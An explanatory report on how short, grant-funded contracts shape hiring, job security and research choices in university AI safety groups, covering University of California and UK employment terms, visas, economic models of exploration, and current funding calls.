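# Grant length, soft money and job security in university AI safety groups

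## How grant money becomes a job in a university AI safety group

University AI safety groups study how to make artificial intelligence systems reliable, controllable and safe. Their subjects include interpretability (finding out how a trained model arrives at its output), evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour), robustness against attack, and the theory of agents that learn what people want. Some groups consist of one professor and a few students. Others are centres, such as the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), which is based at the University of California, Berkeley, and has affiliates at several other universities, according to 80,000 Hours' *University of California, Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*.

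A principal investigator (PI), usually a professor, holds a group's grants and runs the team. The team includes doctoral students, postdocs, research scientists, engineers and a few administrators. Postdocs have doctorates and hold temporary posts, usually for one to three years. Research scientists are non-professorial researchers, often experienced, whose posts usually depend on grants. Philanthropies and governments supply much of the money. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, pays for posts at Oxford and King's College London. The EPSRC, a British public research council, funds a fixed-term post at the University of Cambridge, *Research Assistant/Associate in Ethics and Safety of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, through the government's AI Safety Institute.

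Most of this money comes in grants of one to five years, and a job lasts only as long as the grant that funds it. Critics say this drives staff away and discourages long-term basic research. Much of the evidence on both claims comes from surveys of professors in all fields and from biomedicine, and little comes from AI safety. The standard biomedical grant, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) R01, usually lasts four to five years and can be renewed.

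### Soft and hard money

Hard money is salary funding from the university's permanent budget, which draws on sources such as tuition fees, state support and endowment income. Soft money is salary funding from grants or gifts that end. Universities differ, but they usually fund each type of post as follows.

| Post | Usual source of salary | When a main grant ends |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | Hard money; in the US often for nine months a year, with summer pay from grants | Keeps the post, loses summer pay and the means to employ staff |
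| Doctoral student | A mix of fellowships, teaching work and the PI's grants | Moves to teaching or another grant if the department has one to offer |
| Postdoc | Soft money: the PI's grant or a personal fellowship | Leaves unless the PI finds other money |
| Research scientist | Soft money | Leaves unless the PI finds other money, sometimes after many years |
| Engineer | Soft money, sometimes from several grants at once | Moves to another grant or leaves |
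| Administrator | Hard money in a department, often soft money in a research centre | Depends on which of the two employs them |

The PI decides how to spend a grant and is often the only full-time researcher in the group who would still have a job after it ended.

### From award to payroll

A grant begins as a proposal with a budget, in which the PI might ask for one postdoc for three years. If the funder agrees, it normally makes the award to the university, not the PI. The university may spend the money between the award's start and end dates, a period called the grant duration. The university's research office checks the terms, accepts them and opens an account for the project. The account has separate budget lines for salaries, benefits, travel, computing and indirect costs (the university's charge for buildings and administration).

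Once the group has the money, the PI asks the department to approve a postdoc position, the personnel office sets a grade, and the group advertises, interviews and makes an offer. The successful candidate may have to give notice elsewhere or wait for a visa. She signs a fixed-term contract, which ends on a stated date unless the employer renews it, and from her first day the payroll office charges her salary to the project account. Because funders generally refuse to cover costs incurred after the grant ends, universities seldom write a contract that outlasts it.

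Pay rises also shorten the time a grant can cover a salary. The University of California's *Academic Researchers (RA)* (2022), the union contract for research scientists and similar staff, raised pay scales by 3.5 percent in July 2024 and again in each of the next two years. If a PI budgets a flat salary over such a period, the money runs out before the grant ends.

As the end date approaches, the PI applies for a renewal or for a new grant elsewhere. If that money arrives in time, the university extends the contract and little changes for the postdoc. If it arrives late, the group has a funding gap, the period between the end of the old grant and the arrival of the new money. If a main grant ends and nothing replaces it, the group faces a funding cliff, a sharp fall in its income.

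PIs have two common ways to keep staff employed between grants. A no-cost extension lets a group spend the rest of a grant after its original end date but adds no new money, so it helps only if the group has some left. Bridge funding is temporary money, usually from the university, that pays staff until the next grant arrives. Staff are rarely entitled to it. At the University of California, a side letter to the researchers' contract provides for local committees of management and union representatives that meet once a year to discuss bridge funding for researchers who are themselves PIs, but it doesn't require any payment. Gifts can also cover a gap because they may have no end date, and careful PIs keep such money in reserve.

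### A 36-month grant, month by month

A postdoc may be able to give a project her full attention for less than half of the grant. Suppose a funder awards 36 months of money, including a postdoc's salary for the whole period, and hiring takes six months. A postdoc on a 24-month contract then works from the start of month 7 to the end of month 30. If she starts looking for her next job nine months before her contract ends, at the start of month 22, she has worked for 15 months by then. She divides the remaining nine between the project and applications, interviews and perhaps a move. The project therefore has her full attention for 15 of the 36 months, or about 42 percent of the grant.

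The six months remaining after she leaves (36 − 6 − 24) are hard to use. A newcomer would need time to learn the project and would have to start job-hunting almost immediately. Some universities also restrict short appointments. The University of California's *Postdoctoral Scholars (PX)* (2022), the union contract for postdocs, sets a two-year minimum for a first appointment in the ordinary employee grade. The PI could keep the existing postdoc for the six months, since the university may reappoint her for less than a year when less than a year of work is left, but she may well have accepted another job by then.

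A six-month no-cost extension allows the PI to reappoint the postdoc for a full year. The budget held 36 months of salary and she has drawn 24, so 12 months of salary remain, but the grant ends in six months. The extension moves the end date to month 42, so the new appointment can run from month 31 to month 42. However, she began her job search in month 22, and unless the PI had promised her the extra year by then, the offer may come too late to keep her.

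A longer first contract would help more. If the PI had appointed her for 30 months, from month 7 to the end of the grant, she would have worked 21 months before starting her search, and the grant would have had no awkward remainder. But PIs have reasons to prefer the shorter term, which leaves money for an overrun and commits them for less time to someone they have only met at interview. The insecurity in this example comes partly from the funder and partly from how the university and the PI divide up the grant. Grants and hiring delays vary a good deal, so the numbers will differ in other cases.

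### What groups currently offer

Recent adverts follow the same logic, often with shorter terms than the hypothetical postdoc's. The University of Oxford's *Senior Researcher in Interpretability and AI Safety* (2026), advertised in September, is a one-year post studying the inner workings of AI systems that keep learning after release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative pays for the post, which requires a doctorate and a strong publication record and has a possible one-year extension. Under the nine-month assumption above, whoever takes it would start looking for the next job after three months, unless they learned early that the post would be extended.

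CHAI also offers a one-year term, for a post with still more responsibility. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026) involves leading several research projects, setting research directions and mentoring doctoral students, at a salary of $124,200 to $156,000. An extension depends on performance and continued funding. The duties resemble a junior professor's and the pay is good for a university, so low rank and low wages explain little of the insecurity in this case.

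Other groups set an end date instead of a length. Open Philanthropy funds the University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Research Assistant in AI + Security* (2026), a post in the Oxford Witt Lab on attacks and covert collusion among AI agents. Oxford advertised it in February 2026, with applications closing on 2 March, and the contract ends on 31 December 2027 unless more funding appears. In March, King's College London (2026) advertised a postdoc on monitoring the internal activity of language models, funded by a single Open Philanthropy grant. The contract runs until 31 October 2027, according to King's College London's *Postdoctoral Research Associate/Fellow (technical AI safety)*, a reposted copy of that advert. With a fixed end date, each month spent recruiting shortens the job by a month. Someone who started on 1 June 2026 would have 19 months at Oxford or 17 at King's.

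The Oxford Martin School is also recruiting, until 9 November 2026, for a two-year post in technical AI governance. UC Berkeley's *Postdoctoral Employee* (2025) offers two years, with an extension subject to performance and funding, in a laboratory that has ties to CHAI but works mainly on health and inequality. These adverts are not a representative sample. They show how far ahead new staff can plan when they sign, but they give only the length of the first offer, and a researcher who joins for a year may stay for five through repeated extensions.

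### Notice and renewal at the University of California

The University of California has one contract for all its postdocs and another for its academic researchers, so AI safety staff at Berkeley work under the same terms as chemists in San Diego. Both contracts run until 30 September 2027. The CHAI post above is in the professional researcher series, whose terms are in the right-hand column.

| | Postdoc | Research scientist |
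|---|---|---|
| Minimum first appointment | Two years, though the university may release the postdoc at the first anniversary | One year, if work and funding exist |
| Minimum reappointment | One year, with exceptions | One year until the first merit review, then usually two or three |
| Notice of layoff for lack of funds | 30 days, or pay in lieu | 45 days, or pay in lieu |
| Notice about renewal | Written notice 30 days before a reappointment starts | 60 days' warning of non-renewal, only after eight consecutive years |
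| Limit on service | Five years in all, counting other institutions; six in unusual cases | Eight years at assistant rank |

Despite the two-year minimum for postdocs, the University of California may lay one off before her appointment's end date if "appropriate funding" becomes unavailable, and it alone decides when to do so. It must restore the appointment if the money returns within the original term, and it must give advice on finding another postdoc position. The layoff article does not oblige it to pay her from other funds in the meantime. A postdoc with a personal fellowship must instead be appointed for at least as long as the fellowship lasts.

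At the University of California, a research scientist who is laid off partway through her term because a grant has collapsed must receive 45 days' notice and a reason, and for a limited time she has a right of recall to a suitable vacancy in her unit. If she instead reaches the end of her term with fewer than eight years' service, she has none of these protections. Her employment ends on the stated date without any further action by the university, and the contract does not count this as a layoff. Grant-funded jobs on one-year terms ordinarily end this way. After her first merit review, normally two years in for an assistant researcher, a reappointment must last at least until the next review is due, though the university can still lay her off if the funding is lost.

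### The four-year rule in the United Kingdom

Under British regulations from 2002, an employee becomes permanent after four years on successive fixed-term contracts with the same employer, unless the employer can justify the fixed term on objective grounds. The Supreme Court interpreted the rule this way in a case about school staff whose service was limited to nine years, in a judgment held in The National Archives' collection.

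Whether a fixed-term job becomes permanent after four years depends on the employer's justification for keeping it fixed-term. Employment Law Worldview's *Checking a contract* covers the Lobo case, in which a London hospital trust had employed someone on fixed-term contracts for more than four years and the Employment Appeal Tribunal still refused to declare the job permanent. A hospital's reasons differ from a laboratory's, and the case does not settle whether the end date of a research grant would be enough. Many researchers never reach four years with one employer. The one-year Oxford post, even with its extension, ends after two years, and someone who moves to another university starts the count again.

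A researcher can also hold a permanent contract and still be paid from soft money, in which case the university may make her redundant when the grant runs out. But her permanent status means the university has to consult her, look for other work she could do, and show that it acted fairly.

The British government's guidance page *Unfair dismissal rights* treats the non-renewal of a fixed-term contract as a dismissal, which must be fair if the employee has served long enough to qualify. Qualifying now takes two years, so a university can let a one-year contract lapse with little legal risk. From 1 January 2027, according to the same page, it will take six months. Anyone who takes up Oxford's one-year interpretability post this autumn will therefore qualify well before it ends. A shortage of money can still be a fair reason not to renew the contract, but the university will have to handle the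 dismissal properly.

### When a visa depends on the post

A three-month funding gap leaves any researcher without pay, but it can also force one whose right to stay depends on her employer to leave the country. The H-1B, a common US visa for skilled staff, is tied to a particular job at a particular institution. If that job ends early, US regulations give the holder up to 60 days, or until the visa approval expires if that is sooner, to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. A University of California postdoc on an H-1B who receives the minimum 30 days' notice of layoff would therefore have up to about 90 days in all, while the hiring process in the calendar above took six months.

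A foreign researcher who has to leave the US during a gap between grants may be unable to return on an H-1B visa, even once her old group has money for her salary again. Since September 2025 the US government has charged a supplemental fee of $100,000 on some new H-1B petitions, chiefly those for people outside the country. The CHAI post at UC Berkeley excludes sponsorship of a new petition that would incur the fee. Bridge funding is therefore worth more to her than to a colleague who is a citizen, because a few months of pay also preserve her right to remain.

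The British system is more lenient for people who qualify for a Global Talent visa, because it does not tie them to one employer. People on a Skilled Worker visa are tied to their employer and normally have to find another sponsor within about two months if their job ends.

A postdoc's immigration status can also make her job shorter than the grant could fund. The University of California may reappoint a postdoc for less than the usual one-year minimum when her work authorization is limited, so a foreign postdoc can receive a shorter contract than a citizen on the same project.

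## Why the length of funding could change research and hiring

A short contract takes time away from a project and may also change which problems a researcher takes on. If her job depends on having results by a certain date, she has a reason to choose a method that will probably produce some. Economists have studied this choice mainly in companies, but much of their reasoning also applies to university groups.

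### Untried methods and guaranteed time

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who can succeed or fail in each of two periods. She can use a known method, try a new one or shirk. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but if it does, she learns that it is better than the known method and can keep using it. Manso calls using the known method exploitation and trying the new one exploration.

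Suppose the known method works half the time in each period. The new one has a 35 percent chance of always working and otherwise never works. With two guaranteed periods, a researcher who sticks to the known method can expect 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 successes. If she tries the new method first and returns to the known one after a failure, she can expect 0.35 successes in the first period. In the second, she can expect 0.35 from the new method and 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.325 from returning to the known one. The total is 1.025, so exploring is slightly better.

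If the funder instead pays for a second period only when the first one succeeds, the known method yields 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75 expected successes and the new one yields 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70. The known method now comes out ahead because a researcher whose new method fails no longer has a second period in which to use the known one.

| Funding | Known method | New method (35% chance) | Chance at which the new method breaks even |
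|---|---|---|---|
| One period only | 0.50 | 0.35 | 50% |
| Two periods, the second only after a success | 0.75 | 0.70 | 37.5% |
| Two guaranteed periods | 1.00 | 1.025 | 33.3% |

In this example, the possibility of a second period matters more than a guarantee of one. The guarantee changes the decision only when the new method's chance of success is between 33.3 and 37.5 percent. Exploring is also better, even when renewal depends on success, if a success with the new method is worth 8 percent more than one with the known method.

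The guarantee matters more to someone who would lose her job. Under conditional renewal, a postdoc keeps her post half the time with the known method and 35 percent of the time with the new one. If she values a second period of employment as much as one success, she will try the new method only if its chance of success is at least about 42 percent. A tenured PI keeps her post either way, so she has less reason to avoid the risk. But the PI usually chooses the project, so the postdoc may lose her job over a risk she didn't choose. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) surveyed American professors and found that longer grants made only those with tenure more willing to take risks.

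Groups have more reason to explore than individuals do, because colleagues can share what one of them learns. With two researchers and two guaranteed periods, one can try the new method while the other keeps using the old one, and both can switch if the new one works. The new method then needs only a 25 percent chance of working to break even. Manso makes the same point about teams and adds that a longer horizon also favors exploration, because the worker has more time to use what she learns.

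Manso then adds an employer who sees results but not which method the worker used, or whether she worked at all. To get her to explore, the employer pays no bonus for early success, because it more likely comes from the known method, and rewards later success instead. A worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who does the reverse. For very risky methods, the best contract may reward early failure.

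A series of one-period contracts cannot reproduce this scheme. If the employer rewards early success, the worker uses the known method, and if it rewards early failure, she can do just as well by shirking. Short contracts can still induce exploration when the new method takes little more effort than the known one, but they cost the employer more. They cannot induce it when the new method takes much more effort.

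In Manso's model, the threat of dismissal discourages shirking as well as exploration, so an employer worried mainly about shirking may do better not to offer job security. Manso cites academic tenure as a case where security encourages people to try directions that will probably fail. A research funder has an advantage over the employer in the model, because it reads proposals and reports and can often tell a well-run experiment that failed from a year of idleness. It could renew the grant only in the first case. Manso also finds that exploration requires prompt feedback, so his model supports long grants with regular reviews better than long grants without them.

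Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the idea in a laboratory, where participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. They could fine-tune a previous manager's decent strategy or look for a better location. Of those paid a share of profits from the last ten rounds only, 80 percent ended in the best location, compared with 60 percent of those on a fixed wage and 40 percent of those paid a share of profits throughout. When the experimenters threatened to end the game early after poor profits, only 45 percent of the first group ended there. Promising a payment on termination raised this to 65 percent, which suggests that guaranteed bridge funding or severance pay could offset some of the effect of insecurity. But a game lasting about an hour is very different from a research career, and the fixed-wage result suggests that security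 alone achieves less than security combined with a reward for later success.

### Several grants, one funder

A group with several grants can keep its staff when one grant ends if it can move them to another. For example, a group might have three equal grants that end in the same month, each with a 50 percent chance of renewal. If the decisions are independent, the chance of losing all three is one in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If one funder makes a single decision for all three, the chance is one in two. If one funder makes a single decision for two grants and another funder decides independently on the third, it is one in four. In all three cases, the group keeps 1.5 grants on average.

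Independent decisions on the three grants make a group less likely to lose all its funding but more likely to lose some of it. If each grant has an even chance of renewal, at least one lapses seven times in eight, compared with one time in two when a single decision covers all three. A postdoc paid from one grant still has an even chance of losing that money. The other grants can cover her salary only if their budgets have room and their terms allow her work. A grant for interpretability may not pay for someone who studies robustness, and one surviving grant can't pay three salaries for long. Staggered end dates help because they give the PI time to replace one grant before the next comes up for renewal.

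AI safety groups can have trouble finding funders who decide independently of one another. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expected Coefficient Giving (CG), where he works, to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from its main donor, Good Ventures. CG also advises dozens of other donors in the field. In a comment, he said good organisations still have funding gaps partly because some want to diversify and "non-CG money is scarcer than CG money". A group with one grant from CG and another from a donor who follows CG's advice is less protected than a group with two independent funders. A grant from a government research council offers better protection because different people decide on different grounds.

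Several groups can also lose funding at once if a large funder changes its mind. Staff who leave one group would then find the others short of money too, whereas a chemist whose grant lapses can usually apply to laboratories with other sponsors. A general cut looks unlikely for now. Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The more immediate risk for a group is that funders lose interest in its subject while total funding grows.

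### The case for short commitments

A funder that can stop after a year can back ideas it would otherwise refuse. Suppose a project costs $1 million a year for two years and has a 10 percent chance of a result that the funder values at $15 million. The expected value is $1.5 million, so the funder would turn down a two-year commitment costing $2 million. If a review after one year reliably shows whether the project will succeed, the funder pays the first $1 million and then the second only one time in ten. The expected cost falls to $1.1 million, so the project becomes worth funding.

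In *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) argue that venture capital investors who tolerate early failure encourage entrepreneurs to try new things, but also choose less radical projects because they have given up the option to stop funding them. If all investors promise tolerance to attract entrepreneurs, the most experimental projects may get no funding. This is compatible with Manso's argument, which is about how to get workers to explore after they are hired, whereas Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf consider which projects get started. A funder that guarantees five years of funding may get bolder work from the people it supports but support fewer unusual people.

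Tian and Wang (2014), however, found in *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation* that companies were significantly more innovative when their venture investors were more willing to keep funding companies that were doing badly, especially where the risk of failure was high. The sample includes only companies that went public, so it can't show how many radical ideas the tolerant investors refused to fund, which is the drawback that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe.

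A short contract lets a PI take a chance on someone untested, because a bad hire does less harm if it lasts only a year. A PI who had to promise five years might hire only people with long publication records. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that closed in 2024, also used short contracts. However, a year may not be long enough to judge new researchers, because they will soon be applying for other jobs. A longer contract with an early exit, like the University of California's for postdocs, would offer similar protection against a bad hire. Short terms also affect who applies, since people with families or good offers elsewhere are more likely to decline them.

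Funders also want to be able to redirect money as AI research changes, which it does quickly. Muehlhauser says Coefficient Giving recently closed a request for proposals so that its staff could spend more time helping to create new organisations, partly because they had come to expect powerful AI sooner. The constraint was staff time, and short grants use more of it. A funder with 30 grantees makes 30 renewal decisions a year if its grants last one year and ten if they last three. Muehlhauser says some grantees are already waiting because nobody is free to look at their renewals. Old commitments also tie up little of a budget that is growing this fast. Coefficient Giving committed $519 million to this work in 2024 and 2025 combined, about half of what it expects to commit this year. Flexibility would matter more to a funder with a fixed or shrinking budget.

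The strongest reason for short grants is that they end failing work, but this depends on recognising failure early. In the $15 million example, if the review misses three in ten promising projects, the project is no longer worth starting, even if the funder never renews a bad one. In a later paper on start-ups, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015) argue that investors can hardly learn a new technology's potential without funding it in steps, but each step has to be long enough to produce some evidence of that potential.

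*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind's interpretability team, 2025) gives an example of how hard this can be. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, and got them to reproduce that activity more accurately on the standard measures. Yet it says that the first six months after the technique's early success taught it little about whether the larger hope was justified. The team learned more from practical tests. For instance, it had predicted that detectors built on the technique would cope better with unfamiliar data, but mostly they didn't. It then cut back the work, though it still considers the technique useful for finding things nobody was looking for.

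A funder reviewing this work after six months would have seen improving numbers and might well have renewed it. The team thinks better tests would have shown the problem sooner, so the choice of test may matter more than the date of the review. The team also dropped a line of research without disbanding. A university group could do the same if its grant covered a broad subject and its staff had contracts for several years. A postdoc on a one-year grant for a single technique can't do this, and she has a strong incentive to report that the technique is promising.

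Stopping points also expose good projects to funding shortages unrelated to their merits. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call this financing risk, and argue that investors back less innovative companies when they expect money to be scarce later. More money up front protects a company against a shortage, but it makes the option to stop less valuable. A one-year grant therefore works best when the money for a second year is almost certain to exist and only the project's results are in doubt.

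### Short AI timelines

Some researchers think AI safety in particular has little time for slow research, because AI that transforms the world may arrive within a few years. Research that becomes useful only afterwards would come too late to make that arrival safer. Money and people are limited, so a group that spends five years on basic theory gives up work on current systems. On this view, groups should prefer projects that will produce something useful soon, and funders have less reason to pay for longer ones.

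Versions of this view influence decisions at a large funder and a large laboratory. Coefficient Giving cites shorter timelines as one reason for making grants faster, and last year it set up a team to plan for transformative AI within a few years. Its other AI teams hedge across different dates, and the head of its AI safety grantmaking thinks that "most of our work is worth doing even under long timelines". The DeepMind team particularly values work that pays off within two to five years. It is also sceptical of basic science without clear milestones because it thinks research with quick feedback makes faster progress, and it would be sceptical even if AI matching human abilities were 20 years away.

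But forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive differ by decades. The philosopher Toby Ord bases his essay *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026) on this disagreement. His median date is 2038, and his 80 percent range runs from three years to a hundred. He also cites Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent advocate of short timelines. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work is 2030, but his 80 percent range extends past 2050. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away.

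Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. On that estimate, a project that takes five years to produce results keeps 80 percent of its value, so it is worth choosing if it would otherwise be more than 1.25 times as valuable as the quick alternative. Someone who puts the chance at 50 percent would need it to be more than twice as valuable, and someone who puts it at 80 percent, more than five times. Some slow research can therefore be worth doing even if timelines are quite short, provided the possible benefit is large. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for timelines. He accepts that work done now has an extra advantage because fewer people are working on the problem than probably will be later.

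The best timeline to plan for may also differ between researchers and funders. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare dates for the full automation of AI research in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which they call a rough research note. They suggest that people who can already do useful work on preventing an AI takeover have most influence if automation comes soon, while money has more influence if automation comes around 2035, because new organisations and researchers take time to absorb funding. On this view, a funder has good reason to train people and start research programmes that will take years, even while experienced researchers concentrate on urgent problems. MacAskill and Taylor add that some work that would matter on long timelines has to start now.

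Another reply is that unfinished basic research could still be useful if AI arrives early. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that people could hand it to AI systems capable of continuing it. Without this research, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. His examples include decision theory and the theory of agents, which might otherwise take people decades to make practical.

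Several commenters on Nesov's post disagreed. Charbel-Raphaël thought short timelines still made such research about ten times less useful, because it takes people away from work on present systems, and warned that a mistaken theory could send later AI research in the wrong direction. Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that someone must choose to give the problem to the AI systems, so a theory that AI companies don't take seriously may never be developed further. John Wentworth replied that outside researchers could do this as long as companies sell access to their best models. Lucas Teixeira doubted that this would be enough, since the companies would keep much of the computing power for their own research. Nesov's argument is therefore stronger for a university group that can count on access to advanced models and the money to run them.

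AI could also shorten research projects before it replaces researchers. A project that takes five years by hand might take two with good AI assistance, which would weaken the objection that basic research is too slow. Faster experiments would also make a one-year review more informative. But a group might do better to put off work that AI will soon do easily. Jurkovic suggests delaying projects that need a lot of engineering, which would favour hiring theorists now and engineers later. However, he notes that engineering-heavy results may be the easiest way to earn credibility.

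None of this makes a strong case for short employment contracts, even for someone who expects transformative AI in three years. A three-year contract would cover that whole period, and if a replacement took six months to hire, each departure would leave the post empty for a sixth of it. If priorities changed, the group could give the researcher a different project. Coefficient Giving makes some commitments of this length despite its sense of urgency. Its staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, though neither is a university group.

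## What award records show about the length of grants

Coefficient Giving's two- and three-year commitments to Redwood Research and Epoch AI are ordinary in length, though not in size. Myers and Tham analysed 222,041 grants that American funders made to about 150 large US universities between 2000 and 2012. The median grant lasted three years and was worth $300,000, or $100,000 a year, which is very roughly the cost of one postdoc with benefits.

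Grants of more than six years are very rare, and fewer than 1.5 percent of the grants both ran that long and were worth less than $1 million. A small, long grant, such as a modest sum spread over a decade, could keep one or two people employed whatever happened to the group's other grants. Longer grants are usually larger, and each extra year is associated with about $500,000 more in total and $40,000 more per year.

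Myers and Tham suggest two explanations for the shortage of long grants. Funders may be staging their investments, as in the $15 million example above, to learn from one grant before making the next. Or budgets and regulations may prevent them from offering terms that researchers would welcome. The NIH, for instance, awards money in segments of at most five years, so a laboratory it supports for 15 years needs at least three.

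These figures exclude grants worth more than $2 million or lasting more than ten years. Myers and Tham dropped 37,317 such grants, about 14 percent of those from US funders with a known amount. Both of CHAI's main grants would have been excluded because of their size. Myers and Tham also measured durations retrospectively, so some may include extensions. The data end in 2012, before most of today's AI safety groups existed.

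### Open calls for AI safety research

Most recent calls for AI safety research offer less time than the median US grant. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for cybersecurity research that closed in January 2025, set the strictest limit. The fund, which draws on money from AI companies and philanthropies, allowed projects of up to one year and $600,000. If a postdoc costs her university $120,000 a year, the maximum award would employ her for five years, but the group had to spend it in one. If hiring took six months, as in the calendar above, half the grant period would be over before she arrived, so these terms suit a group that already has its staff.

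Coefficient Giving, under its old name Open Philanthropy, offered somewhat longer grants. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), which had a planned budget of about $40 million, the funder expected a typical project to take between six months and two years. It also offered start-up money for new professors' laboratories, which could help a PI hire before she had won other grants. It offered general support, which an organisation can spend on whatever it needs, only to organisations outside universities.

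That call closed to most applicants in April 2025, and its terms may not be typical of the funder's other grants. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice from a training programme that places fellows with the team, puts the team's 2025 grants at more than $150 million. If the call cost what the funder planned, it made up at most about a quarter of that total. The fellows may assess unsolicited proposals and help write future calls. Coefficient Giving also had another call open in March 2026, for what it terms capacity building. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), a notice to the university's researchers, describes these grants as often multi-year and averaging around $300,000. But the money is mainly for training, events and publications, so it would rarely pay for a research group's core staff.

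The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems and people can cooperate, offered grants of up to two years in its *Research Grants 2025* (2025). It set no upper limit on the amount, though the median past grant was about £150,000 and none exceeded £385,000. If a British postdoc costs £70,000 a year to employ, the median grant would pay for one person for about two years and leave very little for travel or computing. A separate track for early-career researchers, usually within two or three years of a doctorate, allowed at most 12 months and £100,000.

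In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and ARIA, a British government research agency, issued a joint call for proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. It had two tiers, both with a two-year limit, so a group asking for $1 million could get no more time than one asking for $200,000. The five funders consider applications together, which gives a proposal one chance at funding when separate calls might have given it several.

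Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, allows grants of up to three years. Its main 2026 call for AI safety groups, on trustworthy AI, favoured collaborations among several PIs and laboratories and offered computing and engineering help as well as money. Its interpretability call, which closed in May, also offered grants of one to three years, with awards of $300,000 to $1 million, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* notice.

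Students can get a longer commitment than their supervisors. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, pays for five years of a doctorate and may extend the funding, according to its *Technical PhD Fellowships* page. A student with this fellowship can finish even if her supervisor's grants lapse, though she must accept a financial condition if she later joins certain AI companies. The programme is small, with 17 recipients listed in the classes of 2022 to 2026. The institute's postdoctoral fellowship lasts at most three years, according to the University at Albany's *The Vtalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*, a notice for the round that closed in January 2026.

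Neither fellowship is open to new applicants this autumn. The Future of Life Institute is reassessing its programmes and has given no date for reopening them. The pause matters to postdocs in particular, because a personal fellowship pays a salary that doesn't depend on the PI winning a grant.

| Programme | Deadline | Length | Amount | Can it pay salaries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | May 2026 | 1–3 years | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and above | Yes |
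| Cooperative AI Foundation and partners, multi-agent safety | August 2026 | 1–2 years | Up to $300,000, or $300,000 to $1 million | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute, postdoctoral fellowship | January 2026 | Up to 3 years | $80,000 a year, plus $10,000 for research | Yes, the fellow's stipend |
| Future of Life Institute, doctoral fellowship | November 2025 | 5 years, extension possible | Tuition and $40,000 a year in the US, UK and Canada, plus $10,000 for research | Yes, the student's stipend |
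| Open Philanthropy, technical AI safety | April 2025 | Typically 0.5–2 years for a project | Typically $50,000 to $5 million | Yes |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, research grants | Early 2025 | Up to 2 years | At least £10,000, no fixed maximum | Yes, for research staff |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, early-career track | Early 2025 | Up to 12 months | Up to £100,000 | Yes |
| AI Safety Fund, cybersecurity | January 2025 | Up to 1 year | Up to $600,000 | Not specified |

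The table leaves out government money, such as the US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme and the UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund. It also shows the maximum applicants could ask for, whereas the figures from Myers and Tham describe grants that funders made. Many successful projects may have asked for less.

Even so, the comparison suggests that AI safety funders are more generous with money than with time. At the upper limits, the AI Safety Fund offered $600,000 a year, the multi-agent call $500,000 and Schmidt Sciences about $1.7 million or more. The median US grant provided $100,000 a year, and inflation since then accounts for only a small part of the difference. A PI with $1 million to spend over two years can hire four people at $125,000 a year each, but she can't hire two people for four years, which would cost the funder the same and give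 each person twice as long before the money ended.

### Three years of money, paid one year at a time

An award's stated length can also exceed the period for which the money is certain. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the organisation pays for large multi-year projects through a series of one-year gifts or grants, and funding for later years is "not assured". Each year the team submits a narrative and financial report, and the next payment depends on how well the project is meeting the goals in its proposal.

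Schmidt Sciences expects to continue projects that go well, so this arrangement is safer than a one-year grant with no promise of more. But a project with a 90 percent chance of passing each of two annual reviews has only an 81 percent chance of being funded for all three years. If hiring takes six months, a postdoc starts with six months of guaranteed funding, even though the PI can truthfully tell her that the award is for three years.

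One question in the document is whether a PI with such an award could offer only one-year contracts. Schmidt Sciences replies that it can pay several years of a postdoc's salary in advance if the PI's university requires the money to be secured before it hires or advertises. It gives French law as an example and wants evidence that the requirement is real. A university with a strict rule can therefore get several years of secure money for a job that a more flexible university may have funded one year at a time. Universities that want longer contracts for their researchers might benefit from adopting such a rule, although the funder could respond by narrowing the exception.

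The University of California requires appointments for new postdocs to last at least two years, but it can still end them early. A PI at Berkeley could therefore sign a two-year contract with only one year of money in hand. If Schmidt Sciences then did not make a second payment, the postdoc could lose the job unless the university found other funds.

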